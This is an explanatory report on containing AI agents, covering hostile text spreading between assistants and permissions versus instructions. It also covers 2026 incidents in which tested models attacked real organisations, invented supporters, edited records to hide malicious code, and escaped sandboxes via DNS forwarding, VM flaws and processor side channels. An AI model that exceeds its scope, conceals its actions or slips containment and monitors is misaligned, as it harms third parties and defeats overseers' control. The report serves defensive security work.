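Messages can also carry hostile text from one AI system to another. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a worm called Morris II in simulated email assistants. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants automatically stored incoming mail and retrieved it when drafting new messages. Hostile text could therefore pass from a stored message into an outgoing one, which the recipient's assistant would then store. *AgentWorm* (2026) calls the setting a toy sandbox and says that the spread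 stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the hostile message. The attack in *AgentWorm* targeted OpenClaw instead and left lasting changes in the agents it reached.

Agents may also pass on unsafe behaviour without an outside attacker, as when OpenAI's agents shared findings in July 2026.

### When spread grows and when it dies out

Whether a compromise spreads depends on how many new cases each case causes on average, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, *R*. In the simplest model, it is the number of recipients, *d*, multiplied by the probability that each one adopts the text, *q*:

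*R* = *dq*

If an agent passes hostile text to 4 others and each adopts it with probability 0.3, then *R*, the average number of new cases each case causes, is 1.2. One case leads on average to 1.2 new cases in the first round, 1.44 in the second and about 6.2 in the tenth. If the operator cuts the recipients to 2, *R* falls to 0.6. The expected number of new cases then falls each round, and the expected total, including the first case, is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

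*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents. It defines *d* as the expected number of times an affected agent passes its work on before it recovers or someone isolates it. Faster detection therefore lowers *R* even if the connections between agents stay the same.

*R* is an average, so an operator can't conclude from a few small outbreaks dying out that it is below 1. When *R* is 1.2 in this example, there is a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴) that none of the first four recipients adopts the text. If the model's assumptions hold, about 60 per cent of outbreaks that start with one agent eventually die out by chance.

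The model assumes that every agent has the same number of recipients and the same probability of adoption, that recipients adopt independently, and that the text works equally well after each copy. It also assumes that there are always unaffected agents left to reach, but in a real group these run out, which slows the spread. Independence is doubtful when many agents use the same AI model, because a text that works on one may work on all of them.

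A compromise can spread through a system even when it appears to be dying out within each group of agents. Suppose each compromised email agent passes the compromise to an average of 0.5 other email agents and 0.6 coding agents, while each compromised coding agent passes it to 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 email agents. Auditing either group alone would give *R* = 0.5, but each case causes 1.1 new cases overall. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which isolating agents and limiting what persists in their memory reduces the combined figure from 1.092 to 0.381.

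A popular software package can also cause many cases without any chain of agents. If 10,000 agents install it and 1 in 100 follows hostile text in its documentation, there are 100 cases after one step. Even if *R* is only 0.6 from then on, the expected total is 250.

### Measurements from simulated groups

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured how hostile text spreads between AI assistants through ordinary documents. In its simulations, each user had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could affect one another only through files their users exchanged. The researchers planted hostile text in one file and ran 36 workflows, each with 3 to 12 assistants. In the table, a chain of four means that the text passed through the memories of at least four assistants in turn.

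| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs with a chain of four | Probability that a clean reader of a hostile file adopted the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 1.00 |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three hostile files, each early case caused an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants that used GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 per cent of those that used GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

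The adoption probabilities are much higher than the 0.3 in the worked example. At 0.69, *R* stays below 1 only if the hostile files from each affected assistant reach fewer than 1.45 clean readers on average. In practice, affected assistants often failed to copy the hostile text into new files, which slowed the spread because clean assistants encountered it less often.

In the larger simulations, 53 per cent of affected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. One file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and, counting onward spread, accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Screening the most widely shared files may therefore achieve more than imposing the same limit on everyone. Clearing an assistant's memory is not enough while hostile files remain in circulation, because the assistant can read one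 again.

These figures show what a determined attacker could do against permissive settings, not how common such outbreaks are. The researchers tuned the hostile text separately for each model, which took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of the attempts were reaching a second assistant. The main attack also depended on assistants sending their files to an outside server, which restored the hostile text. Strict egress controls would block that version and help keep the files private, which matters because 96 to 100 per cent of affected assistants sent theirs to the attacker.

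*Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, though OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls.

Wu and colleagues measured adoption differently, by giving agents a record of another agent's unsafe work in progress and telling them to continue. Across four model configurations, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95 per cent of 20 scenarios, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. The rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers requested the same harm directly. An agent that seldom starts unsafe work may still continue it. The records came from a modified model, and each agent faced each scenario only once per condition, so the study measures susceptibility rather than the spread of a real outbreak.

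### Do these rules forbid the most useful agents?

An email assistant is useful because it reads messages from strangers, knows its user's affairs and sends replies. Both rules warn against this combination, so one could object that they forbid the agents people most want. Meta concedes that its rule fits some sought-after uses poorly, and the tasks CaMeL failed because of its policy checks show that such restrictions can make an agent much less useful.

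A reliable filter for hostile text would resolve the conflict, but nobody has one. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which 14 researchers broke 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90 per cent. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but against attackers who did not adapt. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that caught every hostile memory from the paper's main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Such a filter is worth having, but that result came from one attack template.

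Human approval allows an agent to have all three properties. In Meta's example, an email agent can read strangers' messages and the user's inbox, but a person checks each draft before it is sent. This takes human attention, which, as Eisenach and colleagues point out, does not scale as models and code do. People can also approve something harmful without noticing. In EchoLeak, the user might have seen only what looked like a broken image.

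Splitting a task into stages avoids repeated approvals. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. In the harness that Eisenach and colleagues describe, a step that opens private source code has no network access, and neither does any later step of the same plan. The agent can't go back online to check something it finds in the private data, so this doesn't work for tasks such as negotiation. Text from the internet also stays in the agent's context, so splitting the task doesn't protect the integrity of internal systems unless the agent also loses the power to change them.

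Narrow outputs let the agent act only in a form that ordinary code can check. In the O'Reilly article's example, a purchasing agent submits a supplier and an amount. The code rejects unapproved suppliers and amounts above $50,000, and sends amounts above $10,000 to a person. Hostile text could still cause a wrong payment within those limits. The method also doesn't work for free text, such as a reply to a customer, because fixed code can't determine whether the wording reveals a secret. An email assistant can restrict recipients this way, for example by replying only to addresses its user has approved, but a person still has to check the content of messages to anyone else.

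## Instructions, skills and permissions

An operator who can't build a filter for some kind of harm can still write a rule into the agent's instructions, such as "never send customer data outside the company". The rule takes a minute to write and covers cases that no software could recognise. But instructions and a lack of skill are different from permissions, though people often count all three as limits on an agent's access.

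- An instruction tells the agent not to do something, and works only if the model complies. Training a model to refuse has the same dependence on the model's own choices.
- A lack of skill means that the agent could try, but would fail.
- An enforced permission means that something outside the model checks the action and can block it.

Only the enforced permission is an access control. The protections also end in different ways.

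| Restraint | What can end it |
|---|---|
| Instruction | the model misreads, forgets or disregards it |
| Lack of skill | a better model, a new tool or a tip from another agent |
| Enforced permission | a flaw in the check, a path around it or a change to the rule |

### A server that is out of scope but still accepts connections

Suppose a company asks an agent to test the security of ten machines and tells it that the payroll server is out of scope. The server is on the same network, and the firewall lets the agent connect to it. The instruction makes a connection less likely, but the access matrix still permits one, and the reach graph still has an arrow from the agent to the server.

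Suppose a company instructs an agent to stay out of its payroll server, and after three months the logs contain no successful logins. The agent may have obeyed, or it may have tried to log in and failed. If it failed, a stronger model could succeed under the same instruction and firewall settings. A firewall rule that drops traffic from the agent to the server would block direct connections whether or not the agent obeys, but the company would still have to check for indirect paths.

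The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar ambiguity in simulated security exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never tried. But GPT-5.5 sometimes built and tested an attack, and when it stopped, its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly referred to scope or harm. The researchers consider this classification of reasons only indicative. If it is correct, GPT-5.5 could try to deliver malicious code more often where attacks are easier.

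### AISI's runs of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI gave agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt stated the scope of their task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, using seven models, that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity.

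OpenAI (2026) described the prompt in a notice about the runs. The prompt instructed the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden item called a flag. It listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. It did not explain what the agents could and could not do with the open internet.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It invented people to vouch for the code and, when someone challenged the change, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another agent had left in public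 and exposed a server in its own environment to the internet.

The network permitted all of this. But the Mythos 5 agent needed the maintainer's approval to add code to the project, and the maintainer refused. AISI judged that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, so the runs did not test that boundary.

AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through the Tor anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled classifiers. AISI had accepted that combination with earlier models, and acknowledged that it was too slow to revisit the decision as models became more capable. It had also assumed that models with alignment training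 might not need explicit instructions about using the internet.

### What 10 runs in 122 can show

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but the models differed widely. The counts that AISI published imply the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

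A count of zero in 44 runs is weak evidence of safety. Even if the runs were independent and had the same underlying rate, that rate could be as high as 7 per cent without making a count of zero very surprising. The rate for any one of the five models is even less certain.

The runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, so they don't represent 19 separate decisions to exceed the scope.

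The conditions were also unusual, so the 8 per cent can't serve as an estimate for ordinary use, where the classifiers are on and most tasks have nothing to do with hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, which may have pushed it towards other methods. However, agents also exceeded the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The runs still show that an agent given a written scope may act outside it, at length and against real people, if the network allows it.

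### Would a clearer instruction have been enough?

The prompt left the rules for internet use vague, so its wording could be at fault. AISI later tested this possibility in simulations with the classifiers off, using another model to generate the results of the agents' actions.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to attack outsiders and added one line to the prompt: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The line reduced attacks from 26 of 50 samples to 4 of 49.

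Järviniemi and colleagues recreated Mythos 5's situation just before it submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the summary of its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. An operator would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where it might work better.

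A plain prohibition therefore prevented most, but not all, of the attacks in both studies. One reason is that a model can reinterpret its instructions, whereas a firewall rule stays the same whatever the model concludes about its authority. In the original version of the ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. The harness always sent the same automated reply, telling the model to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs the model treated this as permission.

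Asking a model whether it understands the rule is a poor way to check whether it will obey. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Five other models did the same, although for some of them the gap between their answers and their actions nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the question.

Behaviour in the simulations may differ from behaviour towards real targets. In a larger set of scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so it might act differently if it believed they were real.

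OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an internal model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have blocked the upload, but within an hour the model found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. Earlier models had given up at this point. The sandbox had seemed adequate partly because those models were less persistent and had not found the flaw.

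### Why a skill cannot be revoked

An administrator can revoke one user's permission without changing anyone else's access. A model's skills, however, are spread through its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes), so there is no separate entry to delete for each skill. A developer usually serves many users from the same weights, so changing them to remove a skill for one user would remove it for everyone.

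Hacking is also hard to separate from legitimate security work, because an engineer repairing a program and an attacker both need to know how someone could misuse it. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports a UK minister's statement that advanced AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two government pilots. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI told the software's developer about the package-server flaws its agents had exploited so that the developer could fix them.

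### Removing skills from the weights

Researchers have tried to delete dangerous knowledge from trained models, a technique called unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reduced models' scores on questions about biological and cyber attacks almost to the level of guessing, with little loss on general tests. The method also damaged knowledge of related subjects such as computer security, which defenders need.

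A model that scores low on deleted facts may still contain them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. Someone who obtains the weights could therefore undo much of the deletion.

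Leaving the knowledge out from the start has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look it up. Filtering is likely to be harder for cyber skills, because finding software flaws depends heavily on general programming ability.

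Another approach is to train a model so that a skill is easier to remove. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained small models so that a chosen ability developed in one part of the network, which they could then delete. If this worked for cyber skills in a large model, a developer could give approved users the full model and everyone else a version without those skills.

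The leading models of 2026 evidently still have these skills in their weights, since testers can elicit them by switching off the classifiers.

### Giving users different access to the same model

Developers can instead restrict who can use a skill. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. According to an AISI letter quoted in The Tribune, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released. AISI had tested it by November, and Anthropic did not need to train a different model to grant that access.

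Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. For other users, classifiers are meant to block dangerous requests.

Checking which account may use which version is ordinary access control. The developer can revoke an account's access at any time, but anyone who steals an approved user's credential may get the less restricted version. A classifier also works outside the model, but it has to infer purpose from text, and a request to find flaws in a login page may come from the page's owner or from an attacker. Making the classifier stricter blocks more attackers but also turns away more defenders.

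Tiered access mainly addresses misuse by people. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model can be dangerous when it obeys a malicious user, and can also break rules while trying to be helpful. An honest company with approved access still has to contain its own agent, especially if the model has fewer safeguards.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Testers have to switch off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do, because otherwise a refusal could look like inability. They also set hard tasks, allow long runs and tell the agent to attack something. These choices weaken the restraints inside and around the model, so the environment has to contain whatever it tries. The developers' classifiers were off in the July 2026 breach and in AISI's runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that classifiers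 were also off in three incidents in which the company's models reached real systems through a misconfigured test.

An environment that withstands one model may not withstand the next. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test, reported in December, on a well-defended simulated network with no planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

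A misconfigured router in the simulated range let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic, so they could contact protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The error did not let them escape the simulation, but it gave them a better start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the network's security design, which suggests that experts can easily miss such errors.

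AISI also cautioned that the test had no human defenders and that some Windows protections were disabled. It still described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Testers with better tools or larger budgets might get more out of the same models, so even a test without safeguards may understate what the models can do.

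After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned evaluations. Restricting internet access makes a test less like a real attack, so AISI is trying to block harmful connections while keeping the ones the task needs. According to its incident report, "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

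### How much a lower rate is worth

Instructions and training can still make a large difference. After the July breach, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised out-of-scope infrastructure during an evaluation of its ability to exploit software flaws. In preliminary experiments, using Codex's production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate to less than 1 per cent of the rate with the simpler prompts used for research models. The harness and the prompt changed together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the prompt's wording.

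Suppose an instruction reduces the rate of attempted violations from 50 per cent of runs to 0.5 per cent. Over 1,000 runs, the expected number of attempts falls from 500 to 5. People could investigate each of the five, and any further controls would have far fewer attacks to stop. Instructions can also cover conduct that no permission can describe, such as misleading a colleague in an otherwise ordinary message.

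But some attempts are still likely, and the lower rate does not limit the damage from any one of them. The average may not apply to other tasks, particularly if an attacker can choose the text the agent reads.

Boundaries also fail, as the sandbox did when OpenAI's model posted to GitHub, but engineers can patch a sandbox. A prompt that fails once in 200 runs may have no identifiable mistake to correct. An administrator can also read a firewall's rules and test them before any agent runs, but nobody can read a model's weights to find out when it will ignore an instruction. The company with the payroll server should keep the instruction, since it will probably prevent most attempts, and add the firewall rule to stop the rest.

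## Sandboxes, offline environments and air gaps

A firewall rule works even if an agent disobeys its instructions, but only as long as the agent can't take over the machine that applies the rule. A sandbox has a similar limit because the code inside it always shares something with the system outside, such as an operating system, a processor or a network, and a flaw in the shared part can let the code out.

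### What each kind of isolation leaves shared

| Boundary | What the two sides still share | What must fail for code to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Process | operating system, and often files and a user account | a file permission or the operating system |
| Container | the operating system's kernel | the kernel, the container software or its settings |
| Virtual machine | hypervisor and physical hardware | the hypervisor, an imitation device or the hardware |
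| Separate machine | network and administrators' accounts | a service on another machine, or the secrecy of a credential |
| Disconnected network | building, staff and storage devices | the checks on what people carry or plug in |
| Disconnected network at a separate site | suppliers, deliveries and visiting staff | the checks on suppliers, deliveries and visitors |

The operating system gives each process, or running program, its own memory, but two processes under the same user account can usually open the same files. A local agent such as OpenClaw, which runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, can therefore read that person's documents without exploiting a software flaw.

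A container is a set of processes that can access only selected files and other processes. All the containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Code can escape the container through a flaw in the kernel or a setting that lets the container control the host (the machine it runs on).

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs it and divides the real hardware between it and other virtual machines. Code that takes over the inner kernel still has to get past the hypervisor or one of the simulated devices, such as a disk or network card, to escape. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few of these devices, so there is less to attack. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* gives Firecracker and Kata Containers as examples. According to The Stack,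 a technology news site, microVMs make escape substantially harder but not impossible.

Separate machines share no kernel or hypervisor, but code can cross the network between them by attacking a service or using a stolen credential. Once the network is disconnected, code can leave only if a person carries it out or makes a new connection. Moving the disconnected machines to another site makes an accidental connection to the office network less likely, but suppliers and visiting staff still bring equipment in.

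Engineers often put one boundary inside another, such as a container inside a microVM. In February 2026, Kata Containers disclosed a flaw that let a container's user run code with full privileges inside the surrounding microVM. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* notes that the flaw was not known to affect the host or other containers. An attacker would have needed a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to get out of the microVM.

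### How well containers and virtual machines hold

When an agent escapes its container, the cause is often a configuration mistake. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested leading models on 18 escape scenarios. The models reliably escaped containers with common misconfigurations or exposed controls, and sometimes succeeded in harder scenarios that involved the kernel or the container software.

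Kernel flaws are also becoming cheaper to find. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had produced 948 working exploits for a commonly used version of Linux, each of which gave an ordinary user complete control of the system. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* puts the cost at $1,279 per exploit. This matters for containers because their main boundary is the kernel, though some of the exploits may not work from inside a container, which can block access to parts of the kernel. OpenAI now advises assuming that a well-resourced attacker with a low-privileged account on an unpatched system effectively has full control of it.

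Ordinary virtual machines have not been a reliable alternative. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a security company's attempt to contain OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber in one. The model escaped repeatedly, and the researcher mainly had to restart the host by hand when its kernel froze. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "too much attack surface", meaning too much code that an attacker can try to exploit. Even a virtual display adds some. The test used a standard product and a model built for security work, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that a stripped-down microVM could contain a weaker agent.

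The Stack points out that OpenAI traced the July 2026 breach to the package server its agents were allowed to contact, not to the design of its sandboxes.

### What counts as an air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and the outside. If a laboratory's computers are networked together and one of them also connects to the office network, none of them is air-gapped.

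A firewall that blocks all traffic does not create an air gap, because the cable is still there and software controls what passes through it. A useful test is whether someone could restore the connection just by changing a software setting. By this test, a computer with its wireless card switched off is not air-gapped, but one with the card removed can be.

An offline copy of the web changes what an agent can read by replacing live pages with saved ones. The machine can still have network connections for other purposes, and whether the agent's code can contact a live website depends on those connections.

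A data diode, a device whose hardware passes data in only one direction, is a borderline case of an air gap. A laboratory could use one to export its logs without letting any reply back in. The laboratory would still have a connection, so it would not be air-gapped in the strict sense, and an agent that could write to the logs could send information out in them.

### How Stuxnet crossed a physical gap

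Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems reportedly had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on removable drives, and a Windows flaw let it run as soon as someone viewed a drive's contents. It could also hide in the project files that engineers used to program industrial controllers, so an engineer could carry it in during ordinary work.

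Symantec, a security company, traced the infections it studied to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers probably infected firms whose staff or files would eventually enter the plant, but it is still uncertain who carried the program inside.

Stuxnet could also update itself without the internet. When two copies connected over a local network, the newer one sent its code to the older one, so a single infected drive could update machines that an earlier version had already infected.

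Once inside the air-gapped network, Stuxnet searched for its target equipment, changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the operators. Its developers couldn't count on sending it commands, so they had to program most of its decisions in advance. The air gap made the attack slower and much more expensive, but did not prevent it.

Any disconnected laboratory has similar openings, because it needs software updates, replacement parts and a way to get its results out. An agent there could put malicious code into a results file, which a researcher might open on a connected computer. Staff can reduce this risk by exporting only simple formats, such as tables of numbers, and by checking each file on a dedicated machine.

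### Anthropic's gap that existed only on paper

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the machines had an open connection, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

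Each test asked the model to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 found that fictional setup instructions named a software package that did not exist. It published a hostile package under that name in a real public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
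- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application.

The false statement in the prompt made the attacks more likely. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on. In two of the four runs, it did so because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. An open network is therefore more dangerous when everyone believes it is closed, since neither the staff nor the model has a reason to be careful.

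Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access. This rate, about 1 in 23,500, doesn't measure how often a model will misuse an open connection, because in many of the runs the model may never have found one or had reason to look. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic discovered it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

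Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let an OpenAI model exploit a real website whose address matched a fictional target. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered a real website during a test and altered its database. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models have caused breaches.

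Anthropic concluded that it should have checked every possible internet path before the tests and monitored the logs during them. Checking from inside the sandbox is easy, because a short program can try to contact an outside server and report whether it succeeds. Such a program would probably have revealed the open connection here, but it only tests the routes its author thinks of.

### The name-lookup service on 20 September

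On 20 September 2026, an agent at OpenAI found a less obvious route out of a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. According to Diario TI, when its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried to contact search engines directly, which failed. It then discovered that the environment's name-lookup service was forwarding queries to the outside, and used it to send messages to a public chatbot.

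Name lookup, or DNS, translates a name such as a website's address into the number computers use to find it. A machine sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer stored, it normally queries other servers on the internet. The text of a lookup can therefore reach the internet even if the machine that sent it has no internet connection of its own, and the answer can bring information back. A reach graph shows this path as an arrow from the sandbox to the resolver and another from the resolver to the internet.

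The agent's direct attempts to connect failed, so a test that only tried to open a web page would also have suggested that the environment was closed. Blocking this route requires removing the DNS resolver or restricting it to answers from a fixed list.

The Straits Times reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France". The questions were harmless, but the agent could have sent other text of its choice by the same route.

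OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule from August under which OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If the rule covered this run, they stopped it about two hours late. The detection worked, so a faster alarm would have made little difference. The failure was in the response to the alarm, which OpenAI could have tested in advance by triggering a false one.

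OpenAI afterwards blocked the route at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved names and record types. It decided not to resume training that model, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days. California's attorney general, who sued the company on 16 November, alleges that it lasted only five, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The difference seems to arise because OpenAI counts from the incident, while the attorney general counts from the public announcement on 25 September.

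### OpenAI's offline environment

On 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it now trains its most advanced models and runs most evaluations without live internet access. Models still have to learn to search, browse and operate software, so the company saved and indexed a large collection of web pages for them to use. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but can communicate only with other authorised agents.

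Saved pages can't reproduce everything on the live web. An agent can practise finding a fact in them, but it can't learn how a real shop responds to an unusual order unless someone builds a working imitation of the shop. Mistakes the agent makes while training offline don't affect anyone's website.

APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes the boundaries that isolate code on Linux machines. The code runs in a restricted container, which limits the files and processes it can use. The container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, and a hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the physical server. Firewalls and identity checks outside the server limit which connections it can make.

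OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, so the environment is not air-gapped. Metrics show whether the training and the machines are working properly, logs record what the agents do, and authentication establishes which people and programs may use a service. Some of these connections make the environment safer, because staff elsewhere need a link to monitor or stop a run. But the agents might be able to misuse each service they can reach this way.

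### What the red-team agents found

OpenAI looked for such weaknesses by setting up red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws. The attackers were agents that used OpenAI's most capable hacking models. Diario TI reports that the agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and received source code and configuration details. Their goals included contacting an outside server, crossing internal boundaries and passing information between environments that should have been separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

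The agents found flaws in almost every service that kept a connection, which gave them "limited forms of internet access", according to an OpenAI post quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. APPSO describes one case in which the agents got a metrics service to contact outside addresses for them, making it a confused deputy.

Agents also combined several flaws to escape from virtual machines, and QbitAI reports that they then ran code on the host. Others exchanged test secrets between separate virtual machines through a shared processor, without using a network. One flaw the agents found was in Brotli, a compression library that many web servers use. Its developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a fixed version until October.

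APPSO reports that some readers objected to OpenAI giving the agents all the tools they needed, while others thought a defender should give the attacker every advantage. The second view is more persuasive for a test meant to find flaws. An agent might obtain the source code through an earlier breach, and a flaw is worth fixing however it was found. But the objection matters for estimates of risk, because the results don't show how often an agent without the code, working on an unrelated task, would escape.

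In its summary of the findings, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. A route that the monitors cover is safe only if someone stops the agent in time, and on 20 September stopping the agent took hours.

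The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This is encouraging, but it may partly be because these particular models had reached the limit of what they could find, and OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today. The company now requires attacks like those in the campaign as part of the evidence before a training run can proceed.

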